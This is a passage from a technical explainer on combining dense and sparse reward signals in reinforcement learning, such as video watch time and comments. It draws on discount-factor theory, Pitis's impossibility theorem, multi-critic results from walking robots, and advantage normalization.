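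*HPO* (2026) analyzes a similar imbalance in group-relative training. With a rare yes-or-no reward, negative advantages outnumber positive ones, and the ratio grows as successes become rarer. At a success rate of 0.24% in groups of eight, there would be about seven negative advantages for every positive one. The positive ones are proportionally larger, so the average isn't biased, but nearly all the information about what works comes from a few updates.

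The policy also influences which data the system collects. In the earlier example, viewers watch football for 14 seconds and cooking for 12, so training on watch time soon makes the policy show cooking less often. If cooking's share of views falls from 50% to 5%, the number of comments on cooking falls from 18 per 10,000 views overall to about 2. The system then has very little evidence that people comment more on cooking, and it collects even less as football's share grows.

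Vastola and Rajan analyze a model in which a program learns to reach a target. The program receives a small penalty for speed at every step and a bonus only if it ends close to the target. Far from the target, the bonus has an exponentially small effect on the average update, so the update mostly reflects the penalty, which favors standing still. Even if the penalty is negligible, their formula implies that starting five target-widths away instead of four makes learning take more than fifty times as long. (The width here includes how widely the program explores.) Sampling noise does not cause this slowdown, because the model averages over a very large number of attempts.

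The same paper also gives reasons to expect a milder problem in recommendation. Delaying the reward until the end of a sequence did much less harm than having few successful actions. Learning time grew polynomially instead of exponentially when the situations the program faced varied a lot, and video viewers vary widely. An ordinary recommendation policy also gets some comments already, which puts it in a much better position than a robot that has never grasped the cup.

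### When the signals agree

In the calculations so far, watch time and comments are independent. If they are positively correlated, the covariance term X_i in the MO-GRPO theorem can matter far more than the weight. Suppose views that produce a comment last 60 seconds on average, while the overall mean stays at 13. The correlation between comments and watch time is then about 0.15. With λ = 1, the sum's correlation with comments rises from 0.003 to about 0.16. Mixing does little harm in this case, but the comment term also adds little. Nearly all of the correlation comes from watch time, so the policy would get more comments even with λ = 0.

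However, rewarding long views can lead the policy to choose videos that people comment on only if the same videos tend to get both. Writing a comment takes time, so views with comments may last longer regardless of the video. That would produce a positive correlation between the two events without leading the policy to choose videos that people comment on.

Kuaishou's live results are hard to interpret on this point. The interaction-only policy increased watch time, which suggests that the two goals overlap. For small changes to the same policy, if a step toward more interactions raises watch time, a step toward more watch time also raises interactions. Yet shares fell under both mixed policies, though by amounts close to the noise threshold. The small-change relationship may not apply here, because the policies had trained for days and the published figures compare them with a different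 ranker instead of with their own starting point.

A slight negative correlation between comments and watch time is enough to reverse the effect. In the worked example, the sum becomes negatively correlated with comments once that correlation falls below −0.0033λ, which is only −0.033 at λ = 10. If the videos that hold attention longest are even slightly less likely to get comments, training a policy on the sum can reduce comments, even though each comment increases the reward.

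## What if the two signals matter over different lengths of time?

A video can affect watch time for the rest of the session, because a dull one may lead the viewer to close the app. Whether someone comments on a video probably depends mostly on that video. So it can make sense to look far ahead for watch time but not for comments.

A mixed reward doesn't allow this. Its single critic moves V(s) toward

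l + λi + γV(s')

Suppose V(s') is 100 and λ = 10. That could mean 100 seconds and no interactions, or 80 seconds and two interactions. A designer who wants to discount seconds by 0.95 and ignore future interactions needs a value of 95 in the first case and 76 in the second. The critic stores only the total, so any γ gives the same value for both. Cai and colleagues gave this as one reason to train a separate critic for each signal.

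### Why Kuaishou ignored later interactions

In live experiments, Cai and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.95 worked best for watch time and 0 worked best for interactions. A factor of 0.95 counts rewards over about 20 views, while 0 counts only the current view. They report these best values in a footnote, without listing the others they tried or how much worse those did. In their offline test on hotel reviews, by contrast, the secondary ratings did best at 0.99, out of five discount factors between 0.5 and 0.999. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because hotel ratings aren't rare in the way comments are.

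Although Kuaishou used a discount factor of 0, its live test counted all shares, so one on the tenth video mattered as much as one on the first. Noise may explain why a policy trained to ignore later interactions ended up with more of them.

With a discount factor of γ, the interaction return is i₀ + γi₁ + γ²i₂ + …. If the events are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the return is

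σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ² / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.95, the variance of the discounted return is 10.3 times that of a single view. In the earlier example, where one clip got three times as many comments as the other, a system using comments alone needed about 3,300 views of each clip to detect the difference. If it scores each clip by the whole discounted return, it needs about 34,000, because the later comments add noise and no information about the clip. The increase in variance is smaller in short sessions, at 8.9 times over 20 views and 6.6 times over ten.

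A one-step advantage avoids most of this noise by replacing later events with the critic's estimate, but then the critic's errors matter. At KuaiRand's comment rate, the expected discounted return in a long session is 0.0024/0.05, or 0.048 comments. A 5% error in the critic's estimate of that return is as large as the expected number of comments on the current view.

Using a discount factor of 0 for both signals would be no better, because the football and cooking clips in the first worked example, with 12 seconds of watch time each, would tie. A shared discount factor therefore either adds noise to the interaction signal or discards useful information about watch time.

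Setting γ_i to 0 ignores the extra chances to comment that people get when a clip keeps them in the app. In a mixed advantage, however, the watch-time critic already rewards keeping people in the app, so this omission may do fairly little harm.

### Does the rarer signal always need the shorter horizon?

An older experiment found the opposite. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained a program to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a good player. To help the program explore, they added a frequent bonus for unfamiliar screens. One neural network learned to imitate the outputs of a second network, whose random settings stayed fixed. The bonus was the imitation error, which is larger on screens the program has seldom seen.

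The program had a separate value estimate for each reward. With the bonus's discount factor at 0.99, raising the game reward's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 extended its horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000 and greatly improved performance. Raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 as well made performance worse. In this case, the rare signal, the game reward, needed the longer horizon. The difference from Kuaishou makes sense if the right horizon depends on how long an action's effects last. A key picked up now may open a door hundreds of steps later, while a comment is mostly a response to the clip on screen.

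These results are uncertain because they average five training runs, and when Burda and colleagues ran the best setting ten more times with newer code, performance was very different. The harm from a long bonus horizon is also puzzling, because when the bonus was the only reward, the program explored more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99.

Burda and colleagues also stopped the return from the game's reward at "game over" but let the return from the bonus continue into the next game. If the bonus return had stopped too, the program might have avoided risky moves that could reveal new rooms. If the return from the game's reward had continued, the program could have collected an early reward, lost on purpose to restart the game, and collected it again.

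Language models provide a more recent case. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, wanted models to solve math problems with less written reasoning. They used one reward for a correct answer, r_c, and another for correct formatting, r_f, and discounted only the first:

R = γ^K · r_c + r_f

K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer earns 0.82 after 200 tokens and 0.67 after 400. The formatting reward doesn't depend on length. Ayoub and colleagues proved that if the set of policies is finite and γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

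The experiments mostly agreed with the theory:

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without discount | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

The accuracy is equal partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose which results to report. For each model and dataset, they took the settings that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training and reported the one with the shortest answers. In a separate test, lower discount factors shortened the answers further but could reduce accuracy.

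Counting every token toward K, including the final answer and the formatting, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point. Models sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. This is a good reason to keep the pressure for brevity away from formatting. The comparison doesn't test whether r_f itself should go undiscounted, because it changed which tokens counted toward K, not which reward was discounted.

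Both of these rewards arrive once, at the end of the answer, so they aren't a dense and sparse pair. The training method, GRPO, needs no critic and always measures the discount from the start of the answer. In a video session, the system instead measures the discount from each new view, which causes a problem when the discount factors differ.

### How the system reverses its own plan

Suppose that the next view offers two options. Option X brings 10 seconds of watch time. Option Y brings 8 seconds and an interaction. Let λ = 5, and let the discount factors be 0.95 for watch time and 0 for interactions. The values depend on when the system compares the options:

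| When the system compares them | Option X | Option Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view ahead | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 0.95 × 8 + 0 × 5 = 7.6 | X |
| On arrival | 10 | 8 + 5 = 13 | Y |

X is the better choice when the system plans one view ahead. When that view arrives, the system chooses Y, although it has learned nothing new about the viewer or the videos.

Kuaishou's system makes a fresh choice at every view and never commits to a plan, so the reversal may seem harmless. But it can distort the choice before it. Suppose the system must first pick one of two clips that viewers watch for equally long. Clip P leads to the choice between X and Y. Clip Q leads to a video that the viewer will watch for 9 seconds without interacting. The critics learn from what the policy actually does, so after P they predict option Y, with 8 seconds and one interaction. The first choice then looks like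 this:

P: 0.95 × 8 + 0 × 5 = 7.6

Q: 0.95 × 9 = 8.55

The system picks Q and gets 9 seconds and no interaction. Choosing P and then X would have given 10 seconds and no interaction. Choosing P and then Y would have given 8 seconds and an interaction, worth 13 in total. With a discount of 0, the system leaves the interaction out of its first choice but still counts the seconds lost to get it.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

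Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that no choice of weights removes this problem in general. The paper starts with a similar example about procrastination. Each day a person either plays, which is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, which is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives these values:

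| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the same calculation gives the same answer, so the person plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

The theorem shows that four requirements can't all hold together:

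| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | The combined preferences meet the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, so that expected values can represent them |
| Dynamic consistency | Today's ranking of tomorrow's options matches tomorrow's ranking |
| Pareto indifference | If every separate objective rates two options as equal, so does the combination |
| Technical conditions | The method works for any set of separate preferences, and each of them can affect the result |

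The proof combines two older results. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights in every state. Dynamic consistency implies that the combined value must have its own discount factor, γ_Σ.

In video terms, take two courses of action that begin with the same clip and differ only afterwards. Let D_l be the difference in their discounted watch time, measured from the second view, and D_i the difference in their discounted interactions. Measured from the first view, the weighted sum gives a difference of

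γ_l D_l + λγ_i D_i

while the combined discount factor gives

γ_Σ (D_l + λD_i)

The two must be equal for every such pair. For a pair that differs only in watch time, D_i = 0, so γ_Σ = γ_l. For a pair that differs only in interactions, D_l = 0, so γ_Σ = γ_i. Both equations can hold only if γ_l = γ_i. Pitis constructs suitable pairs by choosing at random between two policies, with the probabilities set so that the mixture and a third policy score the same on one objective.

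A weighted sum satisfies all the axioms if every objective has the same discount factor. For objectives with different discount factors, Pitis proposes letting the weights depend on what has already happened. After each step, each objective's weight is multiplied by its own discount factor. In the procrastination example, the weights after one day of play are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the person starts work as planned.

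The rewards that result are "non-Markovian", meaning that they depend on the past as well as on the current state and action. Recording the whole past would make the number of possible states grow exponentially with the length of the session. Pitis's method needs only one extra number per objective, which multiplies that objective's weight:

y_i ← y_i · γ_i / γ_Σ

If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so a view counter is enough.

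This takes little work, but the result would be absurd with Kuaishou's discount factors. With γ_i = 0, the interaction weight would fall to zero after the first view and stay there. In the example with options X and Y, the system would keep to its plan and choose X, but only because it had stopped counting interactions. Even with γ_i = 0.5, the weight of interactions relative to watch time would fall to 4% of its starting value after five videos.

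Pitis also argues against strict consistency over long periods, because it lets the first moment's preferences control all later ones. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps. Another, called historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. Pitis tested it on a version of the procrastination problem in which the person gradually comes to value occasional play. A policy with no memory of earlier weights scored 2.635 by the first day's standard, and full consistency scored 3.200. A mixture with 90% inherited weights scored 3.105, and the policy still changed over time to suit the new preferences.

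### What happens if the discounts run from the start of the session?

Operations researchers studied sums of differently discounted rewards long before this. In 1994, Feinberg and Shwartz analyzed the problem in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*. With two signals, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

Σ (γ_l^n · l_n + λγ_i^n · i_n)

where n counts views from the start of the session and the sum runs over all views. This differs from Kuaishou's method, which measures the discounts afresh at each view.

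Feinberg and Shwartz showed that a stationary policy, one that always treats the same state in the same way, can fall short of the best result by a fixed amount, even if it chooses at random. With a finite number of states and actions, however, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the state and the time. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, summarize the main step of the proof, which is to make the time part of the state. In *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007), the conversion is explicit. For watch time and interactions, it gives the reward

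l_n + λ(γ_i/γ_l)^n · i_n

with γ_l as the only discount factor. A single critic can therefore handle two discount factors after all, provided that it knows the view number and the designer measures both discounts from the start of the session. The shrinking weight on interactions is the same one that Pitis derived from the axioms.

Feinberg and Shwartz also proved that the optimal policy stops changing after some number of steps, N. From then on, the signal with the largest discount factor determines the choice, and the others can only break ties. To calculate a bound on N, let ε be the smallest loss of discounted watch time from a wrong choice, and let M be the largest possible difference in discounted interactions, converted to seconds. The bound is the first n for which

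ε > (γ_i/γ_l)^n · M

Suppose γ_l = 0.95, γ_i = 0.5, λ = 5 and ε is half a second. The interaction return can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 interactions, so M is at most 10 seconds, and n is 5. After five videos, watch time alone determines the outcome. Raising λ to 50 only delays this until the ninth video. No weight is large enough to keep the signal with the shorter horizon relevant throughout a long session.

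### Which objective does the sum of advantages improve?

If Kuaishou wanted to maximise the sum that Feinberg and Shwartz studied, the policy-gradient update at view n would use

γ_l^n · A_l + λγ_i^n · A_i

Cai and colleagues used the formula A_l + λA_i, without the outer factors γ^n. Most practical systems leave these factors out, even those with only one signal. Nota (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function, so there may be no quantity that it steadily improves. In one constructed example, exact updates of this kind lead to the worst possible policy. A mixed advantage with λ = 0 is a single-signal update of this kind, so mixed advantages can't have a general guarantee either.

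*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) offers a more useful interpretation, treating the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Under this interpretation, the objective for Kuaishou's sum is total seconds plus λ times total interactions over the session. This is close to what the platform measured, and both parts have the same time preference, so Pitis's theorem doesn't rule it out. The two discount factors are then there to reduce noise, and each introduces a bias by leaving out some later effects. For interactions, γ_i = 0 would introduce no bias if a video had no effect on later interactions. In the example with clips P and Q, the choice of video does affect later interactions, and the bias leads to the wrong choice.

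This interpretation also affects how a team should compare trained policies, because averaging V_l + λV_i over the states a policy visits can weight interactions differently from the training update. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz describe a setting in which the mix of states stays the same over time, so each discounted return is the average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. With Kuaishou's factors, the average V_l is 20 times the average seconds per view, and the average V_i equals the average interactions per view. An interaction would therefore count as λ/20 seconds in the score but about λ seconds in the training update, so a policy could improve by one measure and get worse by the other.

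### Does the inconsistency matter in a short session?

The cost depends on how much a video changes the number of interactions later in the session, and on λ. Take comments on 0.24% of views, and suppose that the current choice changes the comment rate on all later views by a tenth. With γ_i = 0, the interaction advantage ignores this effect. Discounted at 0.95, the omitted effect would be worth:

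| Views left in the session | λ = 10 | λ = 307 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 s | 0.26 s |
| Very many | 0.05 s | 1.4 s |

For comparison, the football and cooking clips differed by 2 seconds in average watch time. The omission is therefore negligible at λ = 10. At λ = 307, the weight that gives comments and watch time equal spread, it is still small in a five-video session but could change which clip the system favors in a long one. Raising the weight enough to make comments influential also increases the effect of the inconsistency.

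The assumed change of a tenth is high for a single clip, so the effect in a real app is probably smaller, but there is little direct evidence. Pitis leaves the size of the loss from ignoring the past to future work. Kuaishou's live test can't isolate the effect of the discounts, because the policy with two discount factors also had two critics. A cleaner test would keep both critics and change only γ_i, for example from 0 to 0.5 and 0.95.

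## Does a separate critic for each signal solve the problem?

Comparing one critic with two while keeping the same discount factor for both signals would show what separate critics contribute on their own. Cai and colleagues used separate critics partly because the signals have different time horizons and partly because a single critic may evaluate a policy poorly when one signal is much rarer than the other. Engineers who build walking robots have reached similar conclusions, and their results are much more favorable than those from video recommendation.

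### How multi-critic learning works

The mixed advantage described earlier is one form of a method known as multi-critic learning, which repeats five steps:

1. The current policy runs for a while. The system records each state and action, and stores the two rewards separately.
2. Each critic trains on its own reward, in the same way as a single critic would.
3. Each critic produces its own advantage for every recorded action.
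4. The system combines the two advantages into one number, for example A_l + λA_i.
5. That number drives a single update of the policy.

Both critics train the same policy, so the designer must still decide how much each signal counts in step 4. The critics can be separate neural networks or one network with two outputs, called value heads. Either way, the system needs them only for training, so the finished app or robot runs only the policy.

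### Why exact critics would change nothing

Take any fixed policy and give both signals the same discount factor. The value of the mixed reward, starting from state s, is

V(s) = E[Σ γ^t (l_t + λi_t)]

= E[Σ γ^t l_t] + λ E[Σ γ^t i_t]

= V_l(s) + λV_i(s)

where E is the expected value and the sums run over all later steps t. The second line needs only the rule that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This rule holds even when the signals are correlated, for example because people who comment also watch longer. The same steps apply to Q(s, a), so the advantages add up too:

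A(s, a) = A_l(s, a) + λA_i(s, a)

With exact critics, mixing rewards and mixing advantages therefore give every action the same advantage, and the same policy is best. Separate critics can improve only the advantage estimates, so if λ is so low that the mixed reward favors the football clip over the cooking clip, they will favor football by the same margin.

Even with imperfect estimates, separate critics sometimes make no difference at all. Suppose the critic is a table with one number per state, and each training step changes that number by

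α(r + γV(s') − V(s))

Adding the watch-time version of this change to λ times the interaction version gives exactly the change that a single critic would make with the reward l + λi. If all the tables start at zero, V equals V_l + λV_i after every step, including any errors due to chance. The same is true of a critic that takes a weighted sum of fixed features.

So separate critics can help only with a more complicated model, such as a neural network that learns its own features. The optimizer can also matter. With Adam, a separate network for comments takes steps of normal size, even though its errors are hundreds of times smaller than the watch-time critic's. If a single critic learns both signals, watch time still accounts for most of each step.

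### What goes wrong if each critic makes its own plan

The proof assumes that both critics evaluate the same policy. Q-learning breaks this assumption because it trains each critic as if every later choice will be the best one for that critic's own reward. In a 2003 paper, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars studied Q-decomposition, a design in which several learners each score every action by their own reward and a central program picks the action with the highest total. They showed that the design can settle on a suboptimal policy if each learner uses Q-learning, but reaches the optimal one if each uses Sarsa, a related method that learns from the action the system actually takes next.

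Suppose λ = 10 and there is no discounting. The system must choose between videos P and Q, which people watch for equally long. After P, the system can show either a video that brings 12 seconds of watch time and no interaction, or one that brings 3 seconds and an interaction. After Q, the next video brings 16 seconds and no interaction.

| Method of prediction | Value after P | Value after Q | Choice |
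|---|---|---|---|
| Each critic assumes its own best video | 12 + 10 × 1 = 22 | 16 | P |
| Both critics assume the video the system will show | 3 + 10 × 1 = 13 | 16 | Q |

The watch-time critic counts on the first video and the interaction critic counts on the second, but the viewer can see only one of them. The 22 is therefore unattainable, and the system gives up 16 for at most 13. In general,

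max Q_l + λ max Q_i ≥ max (Q_l + λQ_i)

so this mistake always makes the future look at least as good as it is. It is most tempting where the signals disagree about what to do next, which is where a good compromise matters most.

Kuaishou's live system avoids the problem because its critics learn from what the current policy does. The robots described below also avoid it. Their designers trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.

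### The evidence from video recommendation

Cai and colleagues tested the critics without training a policy. Using one day of data from the Kuaishou app, they trained a joint critic on the sum of watch time and interactions, and a separate critic on each signal. All used a discount factor of 0.95. The sum of the two separate predictions correlated better with the sessions' actual returns than the joint prediction, by 0.19% for watch time and 0.14% for interactions. They consider a gain of about 0.1% in value estimation large enough to show up in the live product.

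If the joint critic had learned watch time at the expense of interactions, separate critics should have brought a larger gain for interactions than for watch time. But this test could easily have missed such a gain, because it scored the sum V_l + V_i, which mostly reflects watch time if an interaction counts for about one second. Cai and colleagues chose the sum because it later guides the policy. Correlating V_i alone with interactions would have been a better test of how well the critic predicts the rare signal.

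Correlation across sessions is also an indirect measure of how useful a critic is for training the policy. A critic can score well by distinguishing people who watch for an hour from people who watch for five minutes. But the advantage depends on the change in value from one video to the next, which is much smaller, and a critic can get these changes wrong even if it predicts session length well.

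For their 2023 test on the KuaiRand logs, Cai and colleagues also trained a policy with separate critics. They estimated each policy's results by giving more weight to logged views in which the policy would have been likelier to choose the same video, up to a cap. The baseline is again the policy that imitates the logs. Except for watch time, the figures are events per 10,000 views:

| Signal | Imitation | One critic | Separate critics |
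|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 5,338 | 5,510 | 5,519 |
| Likes | 123.1 | 138.6 | 136.7 |
| Comments | 32.25 | 36.28 | 34.13 |
| Hate (lower is better) | 2.304 | 2.951 | 2.108 |
| Watch-time score | 12.85 | 13.07 | 13.00 |

Compared with one critic, separate critics cut hate responses by 29%, but they also reduced comments by 6%, likes by 1.4% and watch time by 0.5%. Cai and colleagues present the drop in hate responses as proof that the method works. Comments are also rare, so their decline is further evidence against the idea that dense signals dominated the single critic.

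The paper's second measure, discounted cumulative gain (DCG), gives more credit for good videos near the top of a ranking. The pattern is nearly the same. Separate critics reduced hate by 10% but did worse on likes, comments, watch time and, this time, clicks.

The improvement in hate may also be partly luck, and the table gives no error bars. If views were independent and equally weighted, distinguishing rates of 2.951 and 2.108 per 10,000 by two standard errors would take about 285,000 views per policy. The full dataset is much larger, but the experiment kept only the 150 most-viewed videos out of about ten million, and uneven weights reduce the effective sample size further.

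Results were more consistent on a TripAdvisor dataset of hotel reviews with eight ratings each. Separate critics beat a single critic on six ratings, tied on one and lost on one. The differences were small, between 0.01 and 0.04 points. Since the ratings arrive together, this suggests that separate critics may help slightly when there are many signals, even if none of them is rare.

### One or two value heads in a video game

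The exploration experiment on Montezuma's Revenge included a cleaner comparison. Burda and colleagues expected two value heads to help even at equal discounts, because each head gives the shared network something extra to learn from, and because the bonus for unfamiliar screens shrinks as the program explores while the game's own rewards stay the same.

Burda and colleagues trained programs with one value head and with two, using a discount factor of 0.99 for both rewards and stopping both returns at "game over". The single head did slightly better. They kept two heads in later experiments only so they could treat the rewards differently.

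This is evidence against a general benefit, but Burda and colleagues had already made the single critic's task easier by dividing the bonus by a running standard deviation of its returns, which kept its scale fairly steady. Combining raw seconds with raw comments would probably be harder for a single critic.

A slight difference in one implementation is also weak evidence about others. *RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt eight kinds of exploration bonus with more careful engineering. In a small grid puzzle where the agent must find a key and open a door, the success rate with the same random-network bonus was 82%, compared with 0% in earlier work. If implementation details can matter that much, a small lead for one head might disappear in different code.

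### Robots that walk on stepping stones

The strongest evidence for separate critics comes from robotics. A walking robot gets frequent rewards for keeping its balance, moving smoothly and following a speed command. The reward for the task itself may come less often, for example when a foot lands on a stone.

Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *RobotKeyframing*, applied multi-critic learning to such a mixture of dense and sparse rewards. Their four-legged robot had to reach given positions or poses at given times. It was free to move as it liked in between, as long as the movement looked natural. One critic learned the sparse reward for hitting the targets, and others learned the dense rewards for style and smooth motion. Before adding the advantages, the method normalizes each one. For two signals,

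A = w_l · (A_l − μ_l)/σ_l + w_i · (A_i − μ_i)/σ_i

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each advantage in the current training batch, and the designer chooses the weights w.

In the video example, watch time has a standard deviation of 15 seconds and comments one of 0.049. Treat these as the spreads of the two advantages and set both weights to 1. A view that lasts 15 seconds longer than predicted then contributes 1 to the total, while a comment contributes about 20. In a plain mixed advantage with λ = 10, they would contribute 15 and 10. Apart from the overall scale and a constant, normalizing is the same as using

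λ = (w_i/w_l) · (σ_l/σ_i)

which is 307 in this example. The formula therefore sets a weight automatically and updates it with every batch. This makes it a larger change than just giving each signal its own critic.

Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that a single critic needs a new weight whenever the interval between targets changes. If a target comes every T steps, the return contains T dense rewards for each sparse one, so a longer interval gives the dense rewards more influence. The conclusion is sensible, but counting rewards probably overstates the effect. Learning depends on the spread of the returns, and if the dense rewards vary independently from step to step, their spread grows only with the square root of T. Lengthening the interval from about 37 steps to about 87 would then increase the dense rewards' influence by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.3.

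To test the argument, they tuned the weights of both methods for intervals of 25 to 50 steps, then trained new policies at 50 to 75 and 75 to 100 steps without retuning. The multi-critic version learned about as fast as before, but the single-critic version took much longer to improve. They published learning curves for this comparison but no final scores. The curves support the claim that normalized advantages need less tuning, but they don't show that normalized advantages beat a single critic whose weights suit the interval.

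### How much did the second critic help?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported much larger numerical effects in *BeamDojo*. They trained a 1.3-meter humanoid robot to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. The robot receives a penalty for each sampled point on its sole that misses the safe surface while the foot is on the ground. One critic learns this penalty and another learns the ordinary walking rewards. The method combines their advantages using the normalized formula.

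The training also had a practice phase, in which the robot walked on flat ground while its sensors showed a map of the stones. A misstep cost points but didn't end the attempt, so the robot could keep practicing. Wang and colleagues trained versions with and without the practice phase, and with one critic or two. These are the shares of successful crossings on the hardest terrain, averaged over three training runs with 100 attempts each:

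| Terrain | One critic, no practice | Two critics, no practice | One critic, practice | Two critics, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 0.33% | 42.00% | 55.67% | 91.67% |
| Balancing beams | 0.67% | 51.00% | 70.33% | 94.33% |
| Stepping beams | 82.00% | 87.33% | 94.67% | 97.67% |
| Gaps | 31.00% | 93.00% | 94.33% | 94.33% |

On stepping stones, the second critic added 36 points with practice and 42 without it, far more than the variation between training runs. With practice, the second critic made little or no difference on stepping beams and gaps, where the single-critic robot already succeeded 94% of the time. On medium stepping stones, it raised success from 83% to 96%.

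Another table in the same paper lists the full method at 82.33% on hard stepping stones instead of 91.67%. Even the lower figure is 27 points above the single-critic version's. All of these comparisons were in simulation.

Performance on the dense rewards also improved. With two critics, the robot's score for jerky movement fell from 1.27 to 0.76. Wang and colleagues attribute this to normalizing the advantages separately, which they say stops the sparse reward from disturbing the regular gait. That may be correct, but the ablation (an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes) removed both the second critic and the separate normalization, so it measures only their combined effect.

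### Robots with an arm, and a test that normalization must pass

In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot to walk while moving an arm. The "twist" in the title is the speed and rotation of the gripper. The robot had one critic for walking, one for the arm, and one for the timing of its footsteps, where the reward is relatively sparse. The method normalizes the three advantages and adds them without weights.

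To compare separate critics with a single critic, Vijayan and colleagues multiplied all the walking rewards, or all the arm rewards, by 5 or 10. The single-critic robot learned only the task with the larger rewards. The multi-critic robot learned both tasks regardless of the multiplier. They show this result in a figure but don't give success rates.

The outcome for the multi-critic robot follows from the formula. Multiplying a reward by c multiplies its advantage, the mean and the standard deviation by c, so

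(cA − cμ)/(cσ) = (A − μ)/σ

and the multiplier cancels. The test confirms that normalization removes a difference in scale, as it must if the critics keep up. It doesn't show whether three critics estimate values better than one. The paper's other comparisons don't settle this either. In one simulated test while standing, the gripper's average position error was 1.8 centimeters, compared with 3.9 for the closest rival, but the rival controllers differed in many other ways.

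The designer still has choices to make after dropping the weights. Each of the three groups gets equal influence, so deciding which rewards to group together also affects how much each one counts. Within the groups, the designer chooses the multipliers by hand, and they range in size from 0.00001 for joint effort to 400 for a failure that ends the attempt.

### Is normalization the missing ingredient?

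In Kuaishou's live test, adding separately computed advantages didn't raise interactions, while similar methods worked well on robots. The formula Cai and colleagues reported doesn't normalize the advantages, which could explain the difference. With raw advantages and a small λ, even a perfectly accurate interaction critic could have almost no effect on the policy.

But the robot in *GUIDE* shows that normalizing each signal is not always necessary. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained this four-legged robot to find its way through mazes after receiving the goal's position only once, at the start. One critic learned the sparse rewards for reaching the goal and the penalty for falling, while the other learned the dense rewards, including progress through the maze and penalties for collisions. In hard mazes, the robot reached the goal in 99.6% of attempts with two critics and 49.1% with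 one, across 1,000 simulated attempts.

Here the method adds the weighted advantages first and normalizes only the total:

A = (w_d A_d + w_s A_s − μ)/σ

The subscripts d and s stand for the dense and sparse rewards. Dividing the total by σ changes both terms equally, so their relative influence is the same as in a raw weighted sum. The four robot systems and Kuaishou's compare as follows:

| System | How it combines the advantages | Result against one critic |
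|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, live test | Raw weighted sum | No clear difference; discounts also changed |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | Normalizes each, then adds with weights | Faster learning at longer intervals |
| Wang and colleagues, *BeamDojo* | Normalizes each, then adds with weights | 91.67% against 55.67% on hard stepping stones |
| Vijayan and colleagues | Normalizes each, then adds equally | Learned both tasks after rescaling |
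| Wang and colleagues, *GUIDE* | Adds with weights, then normalizes the total | 99.6% against 49.1% in hard mazes |

The *GUIDE* result suggests that separate critics can help through better estimation alone. It isn't conclusive, because the weights w_d and w_s exist only in the two-critic version. Unless they are equal, removing the second critic also changes the balance between the rewards.

None of these papers tests normalization by itself. That would require comparing two critics with normalization to two critics without it, at the same discounts. Adding a single critic whose weight gives both signals equal spread would show whether a second critic helps beyond what a good weight achieves. For Kuaishou, the likely size of normalization's effect is unclear because λ in the live test is unknown. If λ was close to the ratio of the two spreads, normalizing would have changed very little.

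The robots' sparse rewards are also much easier to learn from than comments, which are rarer and depend much more on chance. In *RobotKeyframing*, a target comes at least every 100 steps and at a known time. In *BeamDojo*, the penalty can apply at any step in which a misplaced foot touches the ground.

A separate critic can achieve more when it can predict individual rare events. A robot's own movements largely determine where its foot will land, so a critic can learn to predict a misstep. Wang and colleagues found that the humanoid with two critics guided its foot smoothly toward the next stone, while the one with a single critic made most of its corrections just before landing. In the earlier video example, even a perfect interaction critic could predict only how often people comment on each clip, so the policy would still need thousands of views to learn from the difference in comment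 rates.

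## Does rescaling each signal before adding them restore the balance?

The robot designers who divided each advantage by its own spread also gave each reward its own critic, so their results don't show the effect of the division alone. Experiments with GRPO, a common method for training language models, can isolate that effect better because GRPO has no critic. Since 2025, several research groups have changed only how it combines rewards.

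### How group-relative training works

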